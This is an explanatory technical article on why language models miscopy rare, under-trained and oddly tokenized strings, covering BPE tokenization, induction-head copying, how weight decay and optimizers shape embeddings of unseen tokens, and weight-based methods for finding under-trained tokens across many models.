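# Why language models miscopy rare, under-trained and oddly tokenized strings

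## How a transformer copies a string

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token. Tokens are entries in a fixed vocabulary, and each is a word, a word fragment, a character or a sequence of bytes. Most current language models are transformers, an architecture that lets each position in a text draw information from earlier positions. Transformers often copy earlier text. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports that about 60% of the tokens in a popular training corpus have appeared earlier in the same 4,000-token stretch of text.

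A transformer can usually repeat a string exactly, but it often miscopies certain strings. The most famous is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a single vocabulary entry that hardly occurs in the training data of some models. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found that GPT-J and Phi-2 gave it less than a 1% chance of being the next token in prompts built to elicit it. Models also have trouble copying long numbers, hashes (the strings of digits and letters that identify files) and unusual spellings. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, found that leading models copy random text almost flawlessly but write too many or too few letters when copying long blocks of one repeated letter. These failures look similar but may have different causes, depending on which step of the copy fails.

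### Cutting the string into tokens

Before the model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), a compression method that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted to splitting words. BPE builds its vocabulary from a sample of text. It starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighboring symbols into a new symbol.

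Sennrich and colleagues demonstrate this on a sample of four words: "low" (5 occurrences), "lower" (2), "newest" (6) and "widest" (3), each followed by an end-of-word mark, "·". The pair e+s occurs nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". Two other pairs tie with it, and the program takes the one it counted first. The first three merges are:

1. e + s → es
2. es + t → est
3. est + · → est·

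If BPE stops there, the vocabulary has fourteen entries, eleven original symbols and three merged ones. The tokenizer can also split words that weren't in the sample, such as "lowest". It breaks the word into characters, applies the merges in the order it learned them, and returns the four tokens l, o, w and est·.

That sequence is the canonical tokenization of "lowest", the one this tokenizer produces for this text. Other sequences, called non-canonical tokenizations, decode to the same word. For example, l, o, w, es, t, · also spells "lowest", because "es" stays in the vocabulary after the later merges. A word's canonical tokenization can change with the text around it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the name Ralph, which is typically one token after a space and two tokens, "R" and "alph", without one.

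Real vocabularies are far larger. Those that Land and Bartolo examined in 2024 ranged from 32,000 entries in Meta's Llama 2 to 256,000 in Google's Gemma.

### From token to vector and back

The model has no direct access to the letters inside a token. Each vocabulary entry has a number, the number selects a row in a table of learned vectors, and that row is the token's input embedding. The lookup doesn't record that "est·" contains an e, an s and a t. The model can use that fact only if training has encoded it in the vectors or in later layers.

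From this point on, each position in the text has a vector called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers so far have added. Some of those additions come from attention heads, which move information between positions. A head computes a query, a key and a value from each position's vector. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The head then adds the weighted sum of the values to the vector at the querying position.

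Elhage and colleagues emphasize that an attention head computes where to attend separately from what to transfer, so copying can fail in two ways. The head can attend to the wrong position even though the transfer works, or it can attend to the right position but transfer a vector that doesn't identify any particular token.

After the last layer, the model compares the final vector at the current position, h, with a second set of learned vectors, the output embeddings. Each token v has one, w_v. The dot product of the two is the token's logit, its raw score as the next output:

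logit(v) = w_v · h

Softmax turns all the logits into probabilities. For an invented example in two dimensions, suppose h is (2, 1), the output embedding of "w" is (1.5, 0.5) and that of "o" is (1, 1). The logit of "w" is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 3.5 and the logit of "o" is 3.0. If these were the only candidates, "w" would get 62% of the probability. If the output embedding of "w" shrank to (0.5, 0.2), its logit would drop to 1.2 and "o" would become more likely, even though h had not changed.

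According to Land and Bartolo, models such as GPT-2 and Gemma use one table for both input and output embeddings, while models such as Llama 2 and Llama 3 use separate tables. With a shared table, one bad vector can cause errors both when the token appears in the input and when the model has to output it.

### The induction head

In Guo and colleagues' copying task, the prompt consists of a start marker, the source string, an end-of-input marker and a marker that opens the copy. The model must then output the source tokens in order, followed by a stop marker.

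If a model is copying "lowest" and has already written l and o, two attention heads in different layers can work together to find the next token.

The head in the earlier layer attends from each position to the previous one and copies that token's identity forward. The vector at the source's "w" then encodes both that the current token is "w" and that the previous token was "o".

The head in the later layer works from the end of the unfinished copy, where the latest token is "o". Its query matches the keys of tokens that come right after an "o". The "w" in the source has such a key, so the head attends to it and copies its identity to the current position, which raises the logit of "w". The model outputs "w", and the process repeats from that token.

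| Copy so far | Latest token | What follows that token in the source |
|---|---|---|
| l | l | o |
| l, o | o | w |
| l, o, w | w | est· |
| l, o, w, est· | est· | end-of-input marker |

In the transformer that Guo and colleagues construct, retrieving the end-of-input marker ends the copy. When the model produces the first token, the heads have no copied text to match, so the marker that opens the copy has to direct attention to the start of the source.

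The later head is the induction head. Elhage and colleagues described it in 2021 in small attention-only transformers, where it appeared in models with two layers but not in models with one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gave the definition that researchers still use. When the model is given a random sequence of tokens twice, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current context, and its output must increase that token's logit. This rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training, so it suits random strings. Olsson and colleagues also proposed that these heads account for most of what models learn from their prompts. They had strong causal evidence for this in small models but mainly correlational evidence in large ones.

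*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) still treats the previous-token head and the induction head as the standard circuit for copying. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) explains how training produces an induction head in a minimal version of the task. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) finds that only seven of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pass both of Olsson's tests for induction heads.

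Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, provide causal evidence for larger models. They ran each model on a repeated random sequence and on a version with the first half replaced. They then transplanted the output of one head at a time from the intact run into the altered one, measured how much this raised the probability of the correct next token, and disabled the highest-scoring heads. Llama-2-7b could no longer copy lists of random tokens, though it still copied lists of English words, which other heads can copy as whole units. With 32 heads disabled, it paraphrased text it had previously copied, turning "my comments to his lines" into "my comments on his lines". Two other models behaved similarly, while the results for a fourth, Pythia-6.9b, were less clear.

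Feucht and colleagues took the random tokens in this experiment from real documents to exclude under-trained tokens (vocabulary entries that appeared rarely in the training data). Their results therefore cover only ordinary tokens in a strange order, and don't show whether the model can use the same path to copy a token it has hardly seen.

### Where the copy can break

A copy error is any difference between the source string and the model's copy, even a single character. Only the text counts, so a model that writes "lowest" as the tokens l, o, w, es, t, · has made no copy error.

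An error can start at three places between the prompt and the copy. One is the input embedding, where a reading failure occurs if a token's vector does not distinguish it from other tokens. If "w" has such a vector, an attention head can attend to exactly the right position and still transfer nothing useful. The next token, "est·", may also be miscopied, because the induction head finds it using the information that "w" came before it.

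A position error occurs when the attention match retrieves from the wrong place in the source. The usual suspected cause is that the source contains the same context more than once, so matching cannot determine which occurrence to continue from. Length can also hurt copying. Godey and Artzi gave a conventional transformer of 1.7 billion parameters a random sequence followed by its repetition, 2,048 tokens in all, well within the length it was trained on. Its average loss on the second half was 13.8, worse than the 10.8 it would have had if it assigned every token the same probability. Some of that loss may come from rare tokens, since the sequence was drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, but rare tokens alone would not explain why the loss grew with the distance between the two copies.

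A writing failure occurs at output scoring when the right token cannot get the highest logit, even if the model has identified it. The shrunken vector for "w" above is an example. Godey and Artzi point out that attention can retrieve any earlier token, but the token must still pass through the output layer. They trained small transformers on an extremely easy copying task, sequences that repeat one symbol throughout, and accuracy reached only 34% with a vocabulary of 512,000 entries. When they added a component that points directly at an earlier position, bypassing the output embeddings, the models solved the task at every vocabulary size. They attribute the failures to the output layer passing too little of the training signal back to the rest of the network. This problem affects training in general, so it differs from one token having a poor output embedding in a finished model, though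 both arise at the output layer.

A wrong copy rarely shows what caused it. Suppose the model copies "lowest" as "loest". Attention may have landed one token too far along. The input embedding of "w" may have been too indistinct to retrieve, so the model retrieved "est·" instead. Or the model may have retrieved "w" correctly but given "est·" a higher score. Telling these causes apart takes an experiment or a look inside the model.

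### Whole strings and single tokens

Two common measures of copying are exact match, which counts a copy as correct only if the whole string is correct, and per-token accuracy, which is the share of tokens that are correct. Guo and colleagues use exact match and include the stop marker, so a copy that is correct except for one extra letter scores zero.

A simple formula connects the two measures. Let ε be the probability of an error at each token, and assume that errors are independent. The first token is right with probability 1 − ε, the first two with probability (1 − ε)², and a copy of T tokens is free of errors with probability

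(1 − ε)^T

If a model miscopies one token in ten thousand (ε = 0.0001), it copies a 3,000-token string perfectly about 74% of the time. The figure is 97% for 300 tokens and 5% for 30,000. A model can therefore be extremely accurate per token and still be unreliable on long strings, even if there is nothing unusual about the strings it miscopies.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but real errors often aren't. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (Haque, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which presents the same formula as a rough guide, reports tests of eleven open-weight models copying lists of long decimal numbers into program code. On lists of 100 numbers, Llama 3.3 70B reproduced 99.67% of the numbers on average but only 66.5% of the lists in full. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 reproduced fewer of the numbers, 97.38% on average, but 94.5%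 of the lists in full. If its errors had been independent, that average would have produced perfect lists only 7% of the time. The figures imply that a failed Llama run typically missed a single number, while a failed DeepSeek run missed nearly fifty.

No model produced a perfect copy of a list of 300 or 500 numbers in thousands of runs, and the share of numbers copied correctly fell as the lists grew. A constant ε cannot produce that fall. Some of the fall may have little to do with copying, because the best runs on 500 numbers all stopped at around 270 numbers or fewer. Haque and colleagues think this may reflect a limit on output length.

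A model that loses its place once can also appear to make many errors. In *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, Kutomanov (2026) had models reproduce meaningless text while replacing certain words, and re-examined GPT-4o mini's answers. Of the words that should have stayed the same but looked damaged in a line-by-line comparison, 74% came after the answer had lost the structure of the source. Kutomanov's remedy is to align the answer with the source first, then score the loss of place separately from wrong words.

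Error rates also differ from token to token, which is probably the more important departure from the formula for rare strings. Suppose the model always miscopies one token in a 3,000-token source and always copies the rest correctly. The average error rate is one in 3,000, so the formula gives a 37% chance of a perfect copy, but the model will never produce one.

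## How a vocabulary entry comes to be under-trained

Developers usually build the tokenizer from a smaller sample of text before they train the model, and they do not change the vocabulary afterwards. If a string is common in that sample, BPE gives it an entry, and the entry remains even if the string hardly occurs in the model's training text. In 2024 Land and Bartolo found severely under-trained tokens in every model they tested, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

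### Tokenizers that meet new data

The mismatch is easiest to see when developers reuse someone else's tokenizer. For each model, Land and Bartolo took the roughly 2% of tokens whose vectors most suggested under-training and prompted the model to repeat them. They confirmed a token as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1% in every prompt.

| Model | Where its tokenizer came from | Confirmed, out of tested |
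|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | built for GPT-2 | 67 of 999 |
| Phi-2 | reused from GPT-2 | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-J | reused from GPT-2 | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | built on the model's own training data | 10 of 993 |
| Pythia 6.7B | GPT-NeoX's, with the same training data | 14 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | reused from GPT-NeoX, with other training data | 178 of 993 |

Pythia and OLMo make the best comparison, because they are similar in size and share a tokenizer. OLMo has more than twelve times as many confirmed under-trained tokens. The two models differ in other ways too, but the GPT-2 family fits the same pattern. GPT-J and Phi-2 can hardly produce " SolidGoldMagikarp", which is not a confirmed under-trained token in GPT-2 itself.

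Extending an old tokenizer can add under-trained entries. Alibaba enlarged a 100,000-entry OpenAI tokenizer to more than 150,000 entries for its Qwen models, and 2,450 of the 2,966 tokens tested in Qwen1.5 32B failed. The additions included archaic Chinese characters and Korean characters that are valid but never occur in normal text. The number of failures can also differ between models with the same vocabulary, as with Gemma 2B, where 3,161 tokens failed, and Gemma 7B, where 800 did.

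Replacing the tokenizer can fix the problem for a particular string. The 2023 forum post *SmartyHeaderCode* reports that OpenAI's new tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split " SolidGoldMagikarp" into five common tokens (" Solid", "Gold", "Mag", "ik" and "arp"), which GPT-4 handled without trouble. The new vocabulary had new problem tokens, including "SmartyHeaderCode", and kept an old one, " davidjl". One commenter traced " davidjl" to a user of a counting forum on Reddit. Another suggested that such strings were frequent in the tokenizer's sample but that OpenAI later filtered them out of the model's training data. That would explain why a username had its own token, though it remains a guess.

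### Fragments of longer tokens

BPE can also create an under-trained token when the tokenizer and the model are trained on the same text. In the four-word sample from the previous section, BPE merged all nine occurrences of "es" into "est", and all nine of those into "est·". Neither "es" nor "est" appears in the tokenized sample, but both remain in the vocabulary. GPT-2's " TheNitrome" is a similar leftover, from the longer token " TheNitromeFan". In tokenizers that merge bytes, the same process leaves tokens that are only part of a single character.

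Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteToken*, measured how common these leftovers are. For each token they counted how often it appears by itself in tokenized text (F₁) and how often it appears inside longer tokens built from it (F₂), and calculated

R = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂)

For "es" in the toy sample, R is 0 / (0 + 9) = 0. A low R doesn't prove that a token is useless, since prefixes such as "re" also score low. The procedure therefore counted a token as a leftover only if its neighbors were also predictable on at least one side. The token " includ", for example, is almost always followed by one of a few endings. On English web text, the procedure flagged about 5% of the Latin-script entries in Qwen's tokenizer, 6% in DeepSeek-V3's, 8% in OpenAI's o200k_base and 10% in Gemma 3's. These figures can't be used to rank the tokenizers, because the cutoffs differed between types of tokenizer.

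These figures are also much higher than the 0.1% to 1% that Land and Bartolo typically confirmed by prompting. Most leftover tokens probably occur often enough for a model to learn to repeat them, especially since a token that is rare in English web text may be common in code. Typing errors can introduce them into a text. Sun and colleagues give the example of "assembly", normally a single token, which becomes "ass" and "sembly" when someone types a third s.

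### Tokens from a single document

BPE counts every occurrence of a pair, including repeats within one document, so a single repetitive file can give a string its own entry. This can be checked for StarCoder2, a family of open models for writing code, because its developers published the tokenizer's training data. Land and Bartolo traced several long under-trained tokens to one document that illustrated the maximum length of Java variable names by repeating a string of Latin filler text without spaces. The token "BjKPZFq" came from a document full of encoded data, and "Ostschwizertütsch", a name for eastern Swiss German, came from a list of solutions to a word game. Limiting how much each document can contribute to a pair's count might prevent such entries.

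### Preprocessing and configuration errors

Some tokens are rare because developers cleaned the tokenizer's sample and the model's training data differently. The carriage return, an invisible character that Windows places before each line break, is a common example. If developers remove it from the training data but not from the tokenizer's sample, the model never trains on the tokens that contain it. According to Land and Bartolo, punctuation sequences ending in a carriage return are the main source of under-trained tokens in Mistral's models. In GPT-2, the carriage return itself appears untrained, as do the tab and every other ASCII control character except the line break. The Yi model has tokens such as "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly", probably because someone mishandled the code for a line break, "\n", when preparing the tokenizer's data.

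Other entries are unreachable, meaning the tokenizer never produces them from text. A token is unreachable if decoding it into text and tokenizing that text again gives a different sequence. Cohere's Command R had more than 1,400 unreachable emoji tokens, all added by hand and clearly untrained. Stability AI's StableLM2 inherited tokens for multi-digit numbers but never used them, because it split every number into single digits.

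An unreachable token may still have been trained. OLMo's vocabulary has over 200 unreachable tokens made of spaces and line breaks, and many seem to have occurred in training, partly because the tokenizer software changed its behavior between versions. Unreachable tokens matter less for copying, because a user cannot produce one by typing its text.

### What happens to the input embedding

Training starts from random vectors and adjusts them in small steps. At each step, the training program computes a gradient for every weight, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the prediction error. The model looks up a token's input embedding only when the token occurs in that step's text. If the token is absent and the input and output tables are separate, the gradient of its input embedding is exactly zero.

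The vector may still change because of weight decay, a routine measure that keeps weights from growing too large by shrinking them slightly at every step. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, each step multiplies the vector by 1 − ηλ. After T steps without an appearance,

length = starting length × (1 − η₁λ)(1 − η₂λ) … (1 − η_Tλ)

*Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checked this formula against OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model whose training settings are public. At the model's peak learning rate of 0.0004 and a λ of 0.1, a vector loses 0.004% of its length per step and half of it in about 17,000 steps. A token that appears occasionally can regain lost length, but the formula predicts that one that never appears will shrink to a few trillionths of its starting length over the full run of about 1.2 million steps.

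The model has 251 input embeddings close to zero, and 250 of them have lengths between 3.23 and 3.50 trillionths. None of the 251 tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million training tokens, while every token that did occur had an embedding length between 0.11 and 0.60. The sample is too small a part of the full run of 5.13 trillion tokens to show that the 251 tokens never appeared. The 250 clustered lengths are better evidence, because they vary by 1.6%, almost exactly the variation expected from the random starting values. This suggests that only weight decay ever changed these vectors.

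Weight decay can damage a vector even when developers try to protect it. *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (2026) describes a run in which the developers trained new vocabulary entries and set the gradients of the old ones to zero. Decay alone changed the old entries by about 4% over 8,000 steps. English test scores fell to near-random levels, though the training loss looked normal.

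Transformers rescale vectors before each layer uses them, so a short vector is not necessarily a problem. However, the rescaling formula includes a small constant to avoid division by zero, and a vector a few trillionths long is so small next to this constant that it stays close to zero. Liu and colleagues point out that attention in the first layer then fills the position with information from earlier tokens. The result describes the context but contains almost no information about the token itself, so two such tokens in the same place would look alike to the model. This can clearly cause a reading failure. Without decay, each unseen token keeps its own random vector. The model could in principle tell these vectors apart, but it has not been trained to use them.

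### What happens to the output embedding

The output layer scores the whole vocabulary at every prediction, so even a token that never appears receives a gradient. Suppose the correct next token is t, the model's final vector is h, and token i has probability p_i. In plain gradient descent, the output embeddings change by

- η(1 − p_t)h for the correct token, which moves toward h;
- −ηp_i h for every other token, which moves away from h.

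Suppose "w" is correct and has a probability of 61%, "o" has 38%, and an unseen token has 1%. Then "w" moves toward h by 0.39ηh, "o" moves away by 0.38ηh, and the unseen token moves away by 0.01ηh. When "o" is correct, it moves back toward h, but the unseen token always moves away because it is never correct.

Biś, Podkorytov and Liu proposed in 2021 that this common push explains why a model's embeddings drift away from the origin together. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) argues that this explanation is incomplete. In the example, the three changes add up to zero, as they always do in plain gradient descent, so the average embedding can't move. An unseen token would also barely move once its probability became tiny.

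They attribute the drift to Adam, the optimizer that most language models use. Adam divides each update by a running measure of how large that weight's recent gradients have been. Rare tokens have small gradients, so the division enlarges their updates, and the updates no longer cancel. To test this, they trained models with a version of Adam that uses one shared measure for the whole vocabulary. In a model of 125 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the length of the average embedding fell from 82% to 3% of the typical embedding's length.

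For an unseen token, the push away from h leads to an output embedding that gives very low logits in ordinary contexts. Unseen tokens also become hard to tell apart, as Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, show. They prove that for two tokens absent from the training data, each step of gradient descent with weight decay changes the distance between their output embeddings as follows:

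new distance ≤ (1 − λη + ηr²p) × old distance

Here r is the maximum length of h, and p is the highest probability that the model gives either token on any training example. Decay pulls the two vectors together, while differences between their gradients can keep them apart. Once the model gives both tokens probabilities low enough that r²p < λ, the distance between the vectors must shrink.

The proof doesn't cover Adam, so Lazić and colleagues also trained small transformers with AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay. They withheld 100 tokens, and the output embeddings of those tokens became much more alike than those of the other tokens, even with weight decay turned off. They found the same collapse among 99 entries that Google deliberately left unused in the Gemma 3 models.

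When tokens' output embeddings have collapsed toward the same direction, a final vector that raises one token's logit will raise the others almost equally. A writing failure is then likely even when attention has found the right token. The length of an output embedding doesn't reveal this problem, because two vectors of normal length can still point the same way. Liu and colleagues sampled 979 tokens with near-zero input embeddings, and 92% of them had output embeddings at least 0.3 times as long as the vocabulary's median.

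### Shared tables and different forms of weight decay

If a model uses one table for both its input embeddings and its output layer, updates from the output layer also reach the input embedding and keep it from fading to zero. Liu and colleagues searched 291 published models for reachable tokens with input embeddings shorter than one millionth. They found such tokens in 67 of the 190 models with separate tables and in none of the 101 with a shared table. The 67 aren't independent cases, because fine-tuned models inherit these vectors from the models they build on. The affected tokens include pieces of Telugu and Basque words in Nvidia's Nemotron models and Mongolian words in Falcon-H1.

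They also trained four small models that were not transformers, one for each combination of shared or separate tables and decay on or off. The input embeddings of the 500 withheld tokens shrank only in the model with separate tables and decay, at the rate the formula predicts.

Models differ in where they apply weight decay. *OLMoE* (2024) applies it to every parameter for simplicity, since exempting the embeddings made little difference to performance. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) exempts the embeddings because decay made them too small and training less stable. GPT-NeoX and Pythia decay only the weights in use at a given step.

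| Tables | Weight decay on embeddings | Examples | Input embedding of a token that never appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | All rows | OLMoE, OLMo v1.7 | Shrinks toward zero |
| Separate | Only rows in use | GPT-NeoX, Pythia | Stays near its starting value |
| Separate | None | OLMo 2 | Stays at its starting value |
| Shared | Any | Gemma 3 | Is the same vector as the output embedding |

A shared table avoids near-zero vectors, but if the output embeddings of unseen tokens collapse, their input embeddings collapse too. Tokens that never appear in the text get their entire gradient from the output layer. Even for ordinary tokens, the output layer has more influence on a shared table than the input layer does. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter OLMo model and found that about 70% of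 the table's gradient came from the output layer during the first 1,000 steps.

Many larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3, now use separate tables for input and output embeddings. Qwen3 models all use the same tokenizer, but those with up to 4 billion parameters use one shared table, while those with 8 billion or more use separate tables. The same unused entry can therefore have a collapsed input embedding in a small Qwen3 model and a faded or random input embedding in a large one.

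## Finding under-trained tokens from a model's weights

Most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot count how often a token appeared in it. But if the developers publish the model's weights, anyone can look for the traces that training left in the embedding tables. Land and Bartolo released a software package called magikarp that automates this search. It uses the weights to pick out tokens that may be under-trained, then prompts the model to check them.

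### The search

For each model, the search goes through five steps:

1. Set aside unreachable tokens and partial UTF-8 tokens (those whose bytes form only part of a character), because the program can't write prompts for them automatically.
2. Compute an indicator for each remaining token, a number that should be low if the token is under-trained.
3. Rank the tokens from the lowest indicator to the highest.
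4. Take the lowest 2% and prompt the model to output each one.
5. Confirm a token as under-trained if its probability stays below 1% throughout.

The prompts make the task very easy. One describes a device that repeats its input exactly and gives 19 examples in which the token comes out unchanged. Another asks what the token means, right after a sample answer that began by quoting the phrase in question. The last simply repeats the token over and over. The model continues each prompt by three tokens, and the program records the candidate's probability at each position. With three prompts, that makes nine values, and the program keeps the highest:

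P(i) = highest probability of token i over all prompts and positions

"Fishing for Magikarp" confirms token i as under-trained only if P(i), the highest probability the model gives it in any of the test prompts, is below 0.01. Under this strict threshold, a token that reaches 5% in one prompt counts as normal, even if the model would almost always write something else. Land and Bartolo acknowledge that some unconfirmed tokens can still cause errors, so the confirmed tokens are the worst cases and not a full list.

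### Length and direction

One indicator is the length, or norm, of the token's input embedding e_i:

‖e_i‖ = √(e_i1² + e_i2² + … + e_id²)

Checking the length of input embeddings works well for finding under-trained tokens in models with separate input and output embedding tables. In these models, the input embedding of a token never seen in training usually ends up short. Even without weight decay, its starting value is typically small compared with the embeddings of trained tokens.

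The other indicator uses the output embeddings. Those of unseen tokens drift in a common direction during training, so a token whose output embedding points the same way is probably under-trained too. To find that direction, the user supplies n tokens that almost certainly never occurred in training, and the program averages their output embeddings:

u_ref = (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_n) / n

It then computes the cosine distance between this average and every token's output embedding:

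distance(i) = 1 − (w_i · u_ref) / (‖w_i‖ ‖u_ref‖)

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

Suppose the reference tokens have the output embeddings (1.1, 0.1) and (0.9, −0.1), so u_ref is (1, 0). A token at (0.9, 0.1) has a dot product of 0.9 with u_ref and a length of 0.9055, so its distance is 1 − 0.9/0.9055, or about 0.006. A token at (0.2, 0.8) has a dot product of 0.2 and a length of 0.8246, so its distance is about 0.76. The program would test the token at (0.9, 0.1) first. Ranking by length would put the two tokens in the wrong order, because the suspicious token's embedding is slightly longer.

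Land and Bartolo use cosine distance for models with a shared table, where an unseen token's row is not necessarily short. Cosine distance also works with separate tables, but length is more convenient there because it requires no reference tokens.

Later measurements support this division. Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, looked up 97 tokens that magikarp had confirmed in GPT-2, which has a shared table. Only 50 were among the shortest 10% of rows. That is about five times as many as expected by chance, but a search by length would have missed nearly half of the 97, even with a cutoff of 10% instead of 2%. GPT-2's shortest rows belong to frequent tokens. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that many of GPT-2's longest output embeddings belong to rare tokens,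 including known glitch tokens, which make a model behave wrongly on simple requests.

Weaker evidence comes from two small Qwen2.5 models, at least one of which has a shared table. According to vauban's *Tokenizer Embedding Analysis*, the documentation of a software project, the developers asked each model to repeat the 2,000 tokens with the shortest embeddings and 2,000 random ones. They flagged a token if the model's predictions became extremely uncertain in all three versions of the request. In both models they flagged 0.3% of the tokens with short embeddings, compared with 0.3% and 0.6% of the random ones. That is only six to twelve tokens per group, too few to rule out a modest effect of embedding length.

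Cosine distance also has a weakness. Adding the same vector c to every output embedding changes every logit by the same amount, c · h. Softmax is unaffected by a constant added to all logits, so the model's predictions stay the same, but the cosine distances change. With c = (10, 0), the tokens in the example move to (10.9, 0.1) and (10.2, 0.8), u_ref moves to (11, 0), and the distances fall from 0.006 and 0.76 to about 0.00004 and 0.003. The order stays the same in this case, but the distances mean little on their own and should not be compared between models.

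Land and Bartolo noticed that the rows of Gemma's table were very similar, which suggested a large shared component of this kind. They tried subtracting the average row and, separately, removing the direction along which the rows vary most. For Gemma 2B, they confirmed 3,161 tokens using the plain distance, 3,310 after subtracting the average row, and 2,889 after removing the main direction. Neither correction helped consistently across models, so they kept the plain distance.

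### Checking the indicators against training data

OLMo v1.7 7B provides the best test because its training data is public. Land and Bartolo counted how often each token appeared in the first pass through the data and compared the counts with the indicators. All the indicators correlated strongly with the counts over ten orders of magnitude. The weights therefore reflect token frequency in general, not only which tokens are missing.

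Land and Bartolo also ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens and confirmed 191. When they tested only the 993 tokens with the lowest indicator values, they confirmed 175. That 2% of the tokens contained 92% of the failures, whereas a random 2% would have contained about four failures. The number confirmed this way varies slightly with the indicator, from 175 for the length of the input embedding to 177 for cosine distance and 179 for straight-line distance from u_ref. Their summary of all models lists 178.

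This is good evidence, since training counts and responses to prompts are separate checks on the same ranking. But it comes from one model, OLMo v1.7, which applies weight decay to all its embeddings, and embedding length should work best in that setting.

The number of confirmed tokens differs greatly between models:

| Model | Vocabulary | Tables | Confirmed, out of tested | Share of tested tokens |
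|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba v0.1 | 65,536 | Separate | 6 of 1,280 | 0.5% |
| Command R+ | 255,029 | Shared | 75 of 5,012 | 1.5% |
| Command R | 255,029 | Shared | 306 of 5,012 | 6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | Separate | 20 of 639 | 3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 32,000 | Separate | 32 of 639 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 128,256 | Separate | 462 of 2,540 | 18% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | Separate | 556 of 2,540 | 22% |
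| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | Separate | 2,450 of 2,966 | 83% |

Models with larger vocabularies don't always have more confirmed under-trained tokens. Command R has about twice as many vocabulary entries as Llama 3 8B but fewer confirmed tokens. Larger models don't always have fewer, since Llama 2 70B has more than Llama 2 7B. Qwen1.5 has the most in this table, followed by the Llama 3 models, and both extend a tokenizer from OpenAI.

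The method tests only 2% of a vocabulary, so it can't confirm more than 2% as under-trained. That cutoff was generous for OLMo, where fewer than one in five tested tokens failed. For Qwen1.5, 83% failed, so there are probably many more failures among the untested tokens.

Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026) reached this ceiling in *From Where Words Come*. They trained small models of 100 million parameters on program code, with a vocabulary of 32,768 entries and a shared table. When they used ordinary BPE, magikarp tested 646 tokens and confirmed 640 as under-trained, so the true number is probably well above 640.

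They then changed how BPE chooses its merges. Their best version multiplies a pair's frequency F by the logarithm of R, the number of code repositories that contain the pair, and by L, the number of programming languages in which it occurs:

priority = F × log R × L

A pair that occurs in only one repository gets a priority of zero, because log 1 = 0. With this tokenizer, magikarp confirmed 44 of 646 tokens as under-trained. The drop supports Land and Bartolo's suspicion that repetitive sources cause many under-trained tokens, at least in code.

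The same experiment also checks the indicators without using prompts. Chizhov and colleagues removed tokens from the finished tokenizers, starting with the most suspicious, and measured how many tokens it then took to encode new code. Removing 2,000 tokens from the ordinary BPE vocabulary didn't change that number, so the new code hardly used those tokens. With the modified tokenizers, encoding became less efficient after only 100 removals.

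### Two peaks

Land and Bartolo found that in most models the indicator values form two peaks, a large one for ordinary tokens and a small one near zero that contains the under-trained tokens. Weight decay would produce such a gap in the lengths of input embeddings, because it shrinks the embeddings of unseen tokens toward zero, while even occasional appearances in training keep a token's embedding from shrinking that far.

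The small peak helps identify under-trained tokens, but a separate cluster can have other causes. Rakuten 7B is a Mistral model that Rakuten extended with Japanese tokens and trained further. The added tokens form their own cluster, although the search confirmed only 66 under-trained tokens in the entire vocabulary. The added tokens seem to sit apart because their training started later.

Short vectors aren't always untrained. Quemy compared the shortest tenth of the input embeddings in two small Pythia models with the same rows at the start of training. As a group, they had moved as far as the other rows, and their directions were almost unrelated to their starting directions (the average cosine similarity was 0.02), so training had clearly updated them. Only the most extreme rows, such as padding that no token uses, can safely be called untrained.

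### Newer models

Quemy also measured the input embeddings of several recent models. In this table, "shortest 1%" is the length that 1% of the embeddings fall below, as a share of the median length.

| Model | Tables | Shortest 1% | Rows under half the median | Rows under 1% of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Separate | 55% | 1,208 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Separate | 51% | 1,235 | 0 |
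| GLM-4.7 | Separate | 48% | 1,599 | 485 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Separate | 39% | 3,924 | 1 |
| Gemma-4 31B | Shared | 100% | 0 | 0 |

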